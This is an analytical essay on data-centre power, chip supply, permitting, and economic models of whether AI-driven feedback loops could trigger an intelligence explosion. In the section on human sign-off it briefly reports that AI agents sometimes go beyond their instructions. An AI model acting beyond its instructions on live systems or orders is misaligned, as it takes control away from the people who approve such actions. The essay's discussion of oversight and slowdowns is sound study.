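The American Public Power Association cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that developers are still looking for power for American data-centre projects totalling about 600 gigawatts, while signed construction or supply agreements with utilities cover 183 gigawatts. Developers will never build many of these projects. Wood Mackenzie expects about 95 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 if equipment waits and connection queues stay as long as they are.

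Some operators generate their own power while they wait. Shan and colleagues give the example of xAI's Colossus 2, which relies heavily on on-site generation because its grid connection lags far behind. But operators that turn to on-site generation often have to wait for turbines instead. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) warns that weaknesses in the supply of electrical equipment can hold back on-site and off-grid projects as well as grid-connected ones.

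On-site power plants also need permits. The American Clean Air Act gives regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application for a major new source of pollution. An agent could help prepare the application in days, but the regulator's review and the public comment period would still follow. Permitting can delay projects even when factories can supply the equipment. GE Vernova's wind orders fell 40 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because of weak demand for onshore turbines in North America, where customers face permitting delays and uncertainty over tariffs.

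Local opposition can stop a project altogether. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such disputes, found that opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data-centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of these, by value, were delayed rather than blocked. Residents object to noise, water use, higher electricity bills and the loss of land, and better design can address only some of these complaints.

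Skilled workers are scarce in equipment factories and on building sites. Channel Dive reports that fewer young people are entering manufacturing while demand for transformers is rising steeply. An American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, about as long as it takes to build a chip factory and bring it to full output.

### Which limits better design could relax

Some limits come from physics. A signal in optical fibre travels about 20 centimetres in a nanosecond, so it takes about a microsecond to cross a 200-metre hall. A chip running at 1.5 gigahertz completes about 1,500 clock cycles in that time. Engineers cannot make the signal faster, but they can put chips that exchange data close together or reduce how much data they exchange.

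Physics also sets a minimum energy for computing. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information must release at least

k × T × ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At its rated power of 700 watts and peak rate of 13.4 quadrillion operations a second, Jalapeño uses about 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per 4-bit operation, some 18 million times the minimum for one bit. That exaggerates the room for improvement, because each operation erases many bits, but today's chips are still far from the limit.

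Practical obstacles matter sooner. Ordinary transistors leak too much current at very low voltages, and sending a signal along a wire takes energy in proportion to the wire's length. Better design can shorten wires and reduce the amount of data moved, but a much lower voltage would probably require a new kind of transistor.

Limits of supply and permission are easier to change than physics, though often slowly.

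| Limit | Kind | What better design could do | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Physics | Shorten distances, send fewer messages | The speed of light |
| Energy and heat | Physics | Do more work per watt | The need to remove the remaining heat |
| Chip factories, packaging, memory | Supply | Avoid re-spins, get more work from each wafer | Years to add a factory |
| Transformers and turbines | Supply | Use standard models, need less power | Limited factory output |
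| Grid connection | Supply and permission | Reduce demand at peak times, reuse existing connections | Studies and new lines |
| Permits and opposition | Permission | Reduce noise, water use and pollution | Hearings and political decisions |

Doing more work per watt is probably the most valuable of these improvements, because it needs no new grid connection. On the representative 200-megawatt campus, the 25 per cent gain that Shan and colleagues expect from Jalapeño's second version would provide as much extra computing as adding 42 megawatts of the older chips to the existing 167. Owners will probably use the gain to do more computing, so the campus would still draw 200 megawatts.

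Existing sites can also benefit from more efficient chips. In a comparison of early results by Shan and colleagues, Nvidia's 72-GPU Rubin system did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200 system before it. An owner who replaced GB200 systems with Rubin ones could do far more computing with power from the same substation, if the site's cooling and power distribution suited the new racks. The owner would still have to obtain the new chips.

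Chip companies can also reuse factories. Global Semi Research reports that TSMC is refitting part of its Fab 15B to add 25,000 wafers a month within a year. The site already has clean rooms and trained staff, which a new factory would need years to build up.

### Robots and AI-run factories

Optimists reply that automation could speed up these physical stages too. Robots could work around the clock and take over skilled tasks such as winding transformer coils. AI systems could schedule machines better and spot faults earlier, and robots might eventually build the next factories.

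There is some evidence of faster production. GE Vernova shipped about 9,000 units of one kind of switchgear in 2025 and plans to ship about 10,500 in 2026, 17 per cent more. It attributes the growth to leaner working methods, extra shifts, and more automation and robotics, but does not say how much each contributed. In July 2026 it bought Robotech Automation, a small engineering company, to speed up its use of robots. GE Vernova expects to raise its yearly turbine output from 20 gigawatts to 30 by 2030, largely by adding machinery to existing factories.

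Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC built or converted nine factory phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. This shows that supply can grow quickly when customers are willing to pay. However, TSMC did this by working on more sites at once, and a single new factory still takes two to three years by Wei's estimate.

None of this isolates the effect of AI or robots. Robots already carry wafers between machines in modern chip factories, yet a leading-edge wafer still takes about five months to make. Automation there has improved output and quality more than it has shortened the time each wafer needs. Robots might save more time on transformers, where manual work is a larger part of the job, but they could not supply the missing steel.

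Solid-state transformers might avoid some of the manual work by using power electronics to do much of what copper windings and steel cores do in conventional ones. GE Vernova has built a 5-megawatt prototype and plans to deliver it to a large cloud company by the end of 2026. A 200-megawatt campus would need about 40 units of that size, and probably also conventional transformers where it connects to the high-voltage grid.

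### Why people still sign off

Companies still require a person to approve decisions that are expensive to reverse. Suppose a final review of a chip costs $1 million and reduces the chance of a re-spin from 20 to 15 per cent. If new masks cost $30 million, the review saves an average of $1.5 million on masks, before counting six months of lost sales. The same review would make little sense for a scheduling rule that engineers could replace in an afternoon.

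The law often requires a person too. American states generally require a licensed engineer to take responsibility for the structural and electrical drawings of a large building, and software cannot hold a licence. If a faulty design caused a fire, the victims would sue the companies and perhaps the engineers involved, so companies and their insurers want to know who checked the work and how.

Checking is harder when nobody understands the design. An equivalence check could show that a circuit like the "counterintuitive" one AlphaEvolve proposed for Google's TPUs gives the right answers, but engineers who do not know why it works may struggle to adapt it to the next chip or find a fault in the laboratory. Google avoided this problem in its Borg scheduler because it chose a short, readable formula. AI agents also sometimes go beyond their instructions, which is another reason for companies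 to require approval before an agent changes a live system or places an order.

Human review can become the slowest stage, as Verkor's engineers found with Design Conductor. If an agent needs 80 hours to design a circuit and an engineer needs 160 to review it, making the agent ten times as fast reduces the total only from 240 hours to 168. A company could gain more by having the agent produce work that is quicker to check, such as small changes that each come with a machine-checked proof.

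## Whether the gains feed on themselves

Better chips can run better AI models, and better models can help engineers design better chips. If each improvement made the next one sufficiently easier, progress would keep speeding up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) acknowledges that chips have helped to design chips for decades without setting off this kind of acceleration. The difference now may be how much of the work AI does. When AI replaces people in a growing share of research tasks, each advance speeds up more of the research that leads to the next.

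### Three loops

An intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI contributes to it. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, distinguished three feedback loops that could drive one. In the software loop, AI systems write better code and find better training methods, which produce better AI on the same chips. In the chip-technology loop, they design better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI systems and robots help to build more chips.

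| Loop | Time for one turn | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Days for a kernel, about two months or more for a new model | Tests and training runs |
| Chip technology | About 36 months, or 18 if design were instant | Design, fabrication, deployment |
| Chip production | 3 to 5 years for a new factory to reach full output | Construction, equipment, getting the process to work well |

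The two-month figure for training a model comes from Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*, which cites a rival company's report of four weeks of initial training on general data and four weeks of further training. It excludes the time needed to prepare the data and test new ideas. In the five years that a factory might need, a company could complete about 30 such training runs one after another, but fewer than two 36-month chip projects.

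The loops also reinforce each other. A better model can write faster kernels this month and help to design a chip that enters service in three years. The chip-production loop has the longest delay, but it is the only one that adds chips instead of getting more out of each chip.

### A model of accelerating growth

Economists often describe research with an equation that can be applied to the chip-technology loop:

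growth rate of H = c × R^λ × H^(−β)

- *H* is hardware efficiency, such as the number of calculations per second that a dollar of equipment can do.
- *R* is research effort, the combined work of people and AI systems.
- *c* is a constant that sets the starting speed.
- λ (lambda) measures the returns to more effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, it raises the growth rate by only 41 per cent, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.
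- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once *H* has quadrupled.

Feedback enters when better hardware increases the research effort. Suppose *R* rises as *H*^α. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the chips' efficiency would double the number of AI researchers they could run, so α (alpha) would be 1. If people did nearly all the work, α would be close to 0. Putting *H*^α in place of *R* gives

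growth rate of H = c × H^(αλ − β)

Growth therefore speeds up only if αλ is greater than β. The next table uses an α of 1 and a λ of 0.75, so αλ is 0.75, and an assumed two years for the first doubling of efficiency.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| αλ − β | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| First four doublings, in months | 24, 20, 17, 14 | 24, 24, 24, 24 | 24, 29, 34, 40 |
| Efficiency after ten years | about 570 times | 32 times | about 14 times |

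When β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 16 per cent less time than the one before, and the equation gives infinite efficiency after about 12.6 years. It gives this impossible result because it leaves out the limits of physics and the time a wafer spends in the factory, which would exceed the predicted doubling time long before then. The equation can show whether growth would start to speed up, but it is a poor guide to where the acceleration would end.

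### What Moore's law implies

The best historical evidence on β comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared this growth of 35 per cent a year with the research behind it. They divided total research spending at more than two dozen chip and equipment companies by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have paid for. By this measure, keeping the same growth rate took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, an increase of about 6.8 per cent a year.

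This result gives an estimate of β relative to λ. For the growth rate to stay constant, the gain from extra effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty:

λ × 6.8% = β × 35%, so β / λ ≈ 0.19

The chip loop would speed up if αλ > β, which requires α to be above β/λ, or about 0.19. At that threshold, doubling chip efficiency would raise research effort by about 14 per cent. On the most conservative of Bloom and colleagues' measures of spending, effort rose only eightfold, which lowers the threshold for α to about 0.14.

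Economists disagree on the value of λ, but the threshold is the same for any value. Bloom and colleagues mostly use 1 and also test 0.75. λ does affect the speed. If α were 1 and the first doubling took 24 months, the second would take about 14 months with λ at 1, but 18 months with λ at 0.5.

On these figures, ideas about chips have become harder to find, but slowly enough that feedback is still possible. But the estimate may make the loop look stronger than it is. Much of the growth in transistor numbers came from smaller transistors, which required new factory equipment and new transistor designs, and an agent that improves circuits provides neither. The research spending also paid for laboratory equipment and materials, which extra AI researchers would not supply. Chips may also become harder to improve as transistors approach their physical limits, which would raise β.

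α is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what companies do with better chips. A company that uses its extra computing to answer customers' questions adds little to research. It also matters what kind of improvement the chips bring. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates AI's efficiency, the research output from each unit of computing on tasks that AI can already do, from its capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. It compares greater efficiency to population growth among automated researchers. A faster chip directly increases that population, but a million copies of a model that cannot plan a chip's architecture still cannot plan one. Companies may be able to use the extra computing to train a more capable model, which would raise α, but that takes another training run and perhaps new ideas.

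Estimates for software are no firmer. If AI did all the research and had enough computing power for experiments, the software loop would speed up if λ were greater than β. Researchers at Epoch AI and Forethought have both found this possible, but the evidence is imperfect and varies between areas of software. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. One useful experiment would give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and measure the effect on their progress.

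### Adding up today's gains

The gains AI has already delivered show how strong the feedback is now. The next table lists one gain from each of four layers, converted to its effect on how much computing a whole site can do.

| Gain | Headline figure | Share of the whole | Total computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Borg scheduling rule | 0.7% of resources recovered | 0.7% of resources | × 1.007 |
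| AlphaEvolve's Gemini kernel | Kernel runs 23% faster | 1% of training time | × 1.010 |
| Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits | 8 to 10% smaller | 4.5% of the chip, if these circuits fill half of it | × 1.047 |
| Google's cooling control | 40% less cooling energy | 2.9% of the site's energy, at a PUE of 1.10 | × 1.030 |
| All four together | | | × 1.10 |

Together, the four gains would realistically add about 10 per cent to a site's computing. Multiplying the headline figures would suggest 2.3 times as much computing, but that treats each figure as if it applied to the whole site. Even the 10 per cent rests on generous assumptions. The chip's designers would have to fill the freed area with useful circuits, although memory often limits a chip's speed. The cooling saving would have to hold on the hottest day of the year, and the owner would have to buy more chips to use the freed power. No single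 company has reported all four gains.

Better kernels could make the total much larger. If AI-written kernels made a whole model run 1.25 times as fast, as in the illustration for Jalapeño, the four gains would multiply to about 1.36.

Epoch AI's estimates show how these totals compare with the industry's ordinary growth. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), it estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), it puts the fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score at about 13-fold a year. The time in which a trend produces the same gain is

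weeks = 52 × ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth factor)

| | Growth in chip sales that gives the same gain | Fall in cost that gives the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four gains, × 1.10 | About 5 weeks | About 2 weeks |
| With much better kernels, × 1.36 | About 4 months | About 6 weeks |

The comparison slightly understates AI's contribution, because some of it is already part of these trends. The fall in cost includes faster kernels and better training methods, which AI may have helped to find. The table also leaves out the engineers' time that AI saved. But the four gains happened only once, and the trends have continued for years. To keep up even with the growth in chip sales, AI would have to find another 10 per cent every five weeks.

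A 10 per cent gain would also do little to speed up the next one. If α is 0.3, λ is 0.75 and β is 0.14, the chip loop accelerates, because αλ is 0.225, which exceeds β by 0.085. A 10 per cent improvement in efficiency would then multiply the growth rate by 1.1^0.085, or about 1.008. If efficiency had been growing by 10 per cent a year, it would now grow by about 10.1 per cent. A loop can therefore be mathematically self-reinforcing for years before anyone could detect the acceleration.

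### The argument for fast compounding

Those who expect fast compounding argue that today's gains are a poor guide to future ones, because AI is only starting to do research. Their best evidence comes from the AI companies. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of this acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate from these figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, under even the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent.

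To speed up progress 1.7-fold, AI has to make researchers more than 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. If progress rose with the square root of the researchers' work, for instance, AI would have had to make them 2.9 times as productive.

All the forecasters behind the update now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development down substantially. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They reached similar dates in several ways:

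- Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line puts the milestone in July or September 2027, without any further speed-up from automation.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated puts it in late 2027.
- Extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work puts it in mid-2028. Staff may exaggerate the benefit.
- The group's full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027.

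These methods are not fully independent, because several rely on the same METR estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that acceleration on a logarithmic scale, its own contribution is between about 1.2 and 2.4 times, with a central estimate of 1.7. A contribution of 1.2 would be much less remarkable than one of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, call part of their analysis highly preliminary and say the modelling may contain errors, though they think errors are unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

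Better chips play almost no part in this forecast. A 36-month chip project that began in November 2026 would put its chips into service in late 2029, and even instant design would bring that forward only to the middle of 2028. If the forecast is right, the AI that matches the best researchers would run on chips that people had already largely designed.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why weak feedback loops might add up to a strong one. In its economic model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simplified version, suppose β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5 in both software and chip design. If each field's progress boosted only its own research, with a strength (αλ) of 0.3, growth in both would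 slow down. If each also boosted the other's research with a strength of 0.3, and the two advanced together, the total of 0.6 would exceed 0.5 and growth would speed up.

In one simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other fields. Growth became infinite within six years. As with the 12.6 years in the simpler equation, this means growth would become extremely fast until it met a limit the model leaves out. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result as long as AI takes over tasks quickly enough. A new chip factory can take nearly six years to reach full output, so much of the growth would have to come from software and better use of existing factories.

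### Companies trying to close the loop

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, left Google in 2025 and founded Ricursive Intelligence to build this loop between AI and chips. Jon Peddie Research's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* reports that the company raised $35 million in its first funding round, led by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Goldie argues that designing a chip takes two to three years, so by the time it is ready, AI researchers have moved on to algorithms it was not designed for. She says Ricursive's approach cuts design time from years to weeks, so that chips and models can develop together.

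The strongest part of this argument is that quick, cheap design would change which chips get made. A company now has to sell or use many chips to recover the cost of designing one, which favours general-purpose accelerators. If design cost little, companies could order chips for particular models and uses. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, an interview with Goldie and Mirhoseini, calls this a move from "fabless" to "designless". A fabless company designs chips and pays a factory to make them, and a designless one would also leave most of the design to AI. Jalapeño's efficiency suggests that specialisation can make chips much more efficient, though it was not Jalapeño's only advantage.

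Even if design took only weeks, each cycle would take about a year and a half, because fabrication and deployment would be no faster. Masks would also remain expensive, which limits how many specialised chips are worth making. Ricursive could still gain from starting designs later, because a design finished a month before it goes to the factory can suit much newer algorithms than one that engineers began 18 months earlier.

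Ricursive has so far shown a language model but reported no finished chip from its chip-design platform. The model, Ripple-65B Preview, is a general-purpose version of the one behind the platform and cost $32 million to develop. It scored 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, slightly ahead of much larger American models whose weights anyone can download. Ricursive designed it to run efficiently on Nvidia's hardware. For the gains to feed on themselves, a chip that the platform designed would have to train or run a later model better than the chips Ricursive could buy.

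A separate company with nearly the same name, Recursive, is working on the software loop. It aims for "recursively self-improving superintelligence" (Constantin, 2026, *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*). Its first release, Flint, is a small coding model that runs on a laptop. Recursive's own AI did much of the work, which shows that AI can help to build a model. But a loop would require Flint, or what the AI learned from making it, to speed up work on the next model.

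### Experiments as a brake

Sceptics of a software explosion reply that AI research also needs computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes research as having two inputs, thinking and computing, and examines how far one can replace the other. If researchers must train a model to learn whether an idea works, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

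Economists describe this with a formula in which *L* is the amount of thinking, *C* is the amount of computing and both start at 1:

research input = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. In that case, as *L* grows without limit and computing stays fixed, *L*^ρ shrinks to zero and the formula approaches (½)^(1/ρ), which is the most that unlimited thinking could achieve.

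| ρ | Maximum speed-up from unlimited AI researchers |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −1 | 2 times |

A separate essay with a similar title, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, also gives a limit of roughly 30 times for a ρ of −0.2. Small differences in ρ separate a modest speed-up from a transformative one, and the essay quotes Epoch AI as saying that nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. A 30-fold limit would rule out endless acceleration but still allow a year's software progress in under two weeks.

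Chip design gives some support to the sceptics. When AI agents at Berkeley extended the BOOM processor, testing the new designs took far more computing than writing them. AI could write many more designs for little money, but they would still need to be simulated.

AI could also choose better experiments, which can greatly reduce the computing a model needs. Before training Ripple, researchers at Ricursive Intelligence tried a series of changes on small models and kept those that worked. At 4 billion parameters, their final recipe matched the published recipe they had started from on code with as little as one-sixteenth of the computing. If AI systems learned to make such savings routinely, the same number of chips could support far more research.

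The same tests show why small experiments cannot replace all the large ones. One change to the model's design helped small models but made no difference at 4 billion parameters, so Ricursive rejected it. Another made no difference to small models but started to help at 4 billion. A team that tested only small models would have got both decisions wrong. The largest training runs are therefore likely to stay a bottleneck that more chips would relieve but more AI researchers could not.

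### Organisations and the pace of change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They argue, though, that the world changes only as fast as companies, regulators and professions can adapt. For example, AI may find promising drugs much sooner, but clinical trials still take years.

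They treat such a bottleneck as the start of the analysis, then ask how to speed up the slow step safely. The power supply of data centres fits this view well. PJM's new rules and the agreements to use less power at peak times both shorten waits for grid connections, mostly because people agreed to do things differently. An AI system could at most have proposed these changes or helped carry them out.

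Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that current evidence shows AI is close to automating research. Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks whose answers a program can check, and the researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had agents carry out open-ended research projects, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. In chip design, likewise, agents can shrink a circuit when an equivalence check confirms each version, but people still choose the architecture in the best-documented projects.

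METR's estimate is the best reply, because it is meant to cover a whole company's progress, including the work that no program can check. The two findings are compatible if AI speeds up the engineering around research while people still supply the ideas. They would conflict if the company's pace kept rising while agents still could not do open-ended research, because the supply of people's ideas would eventually limit the pace. Both sides can therefore learn from the same measurements over the next year or two.

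Organisations can also slow the loop on purpose, and the AI Futures Project's forecast is conditional on whether they do. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowdown because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a November Ars Technica report that Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model over such concerns and introducing a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. A 14-day wait would add a quarter to an eight-week training run, but only about 1 per cent to a three-year chip project. Deliberate delays matter most for software, the loop with the fewest physical delays.

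### Cheaper computing and energy use

More efficient chips use less energy for the same work, but they also make computing cheaper, so people use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in many more places.

Whether total energy use rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), which measures how strongly demand responds to price. If the price of computing falls in proportion to its energy use, then

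total energy use ∝ efficiency^(ε − 1)

Energy use rises if ε is greater than 1 and falls if it is less than 1. Suppose a new chip costs the same and draws the same power as the old one but does 25 per cent more work. If ε is 1.5, people will use 40 per cent more computing and energy use will rise by 12 per cent. If ε is 0.5, they will use 12 per cent more computing and energy use will fall by 11 per cent.

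Better cooling has a much smaller rebound, because it saves only electricity, and electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Electricity makes up about 8 per cent of yearly costs on the representative 200-megawatt campus, if the computing equipment lasts 5 years and everything else lasts 20. A 2.9 per cent energy saving from cooling control would make computing only about 0.2 per cent cheaper. Even with an ε of 1.5, people would use about 0.3 per cent more computing, and total energy use would still fall by 2.6 per cent. This assumes the owner keeps the same number of chips. An owner short of power would use the saving to run more chips, and the site would draw as much power as before.

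Nobody has a reliable value of ε for AI computing. The cost of this computing has fallen quickly while data centres have used more electricity, which is consistent with an elasticity above 1. But AI models have also become far more capable, and companies have invested heavily in expectation of future demand, so energy use might have risen even at constant prices. In the short run, the supply of chips and grid connections also limits how much extra computing anyone can buy, however cheap it becomes.

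The chip-technology loop depends on this rebound. Better chips speed up research only if companies use them to do more computing. A company that used them only to cut its electricity bill would have no more AI researchers than before. So if the gains start to feed on themselves, total energy use will probably rise, unless efficiency improves faster than computing grows.
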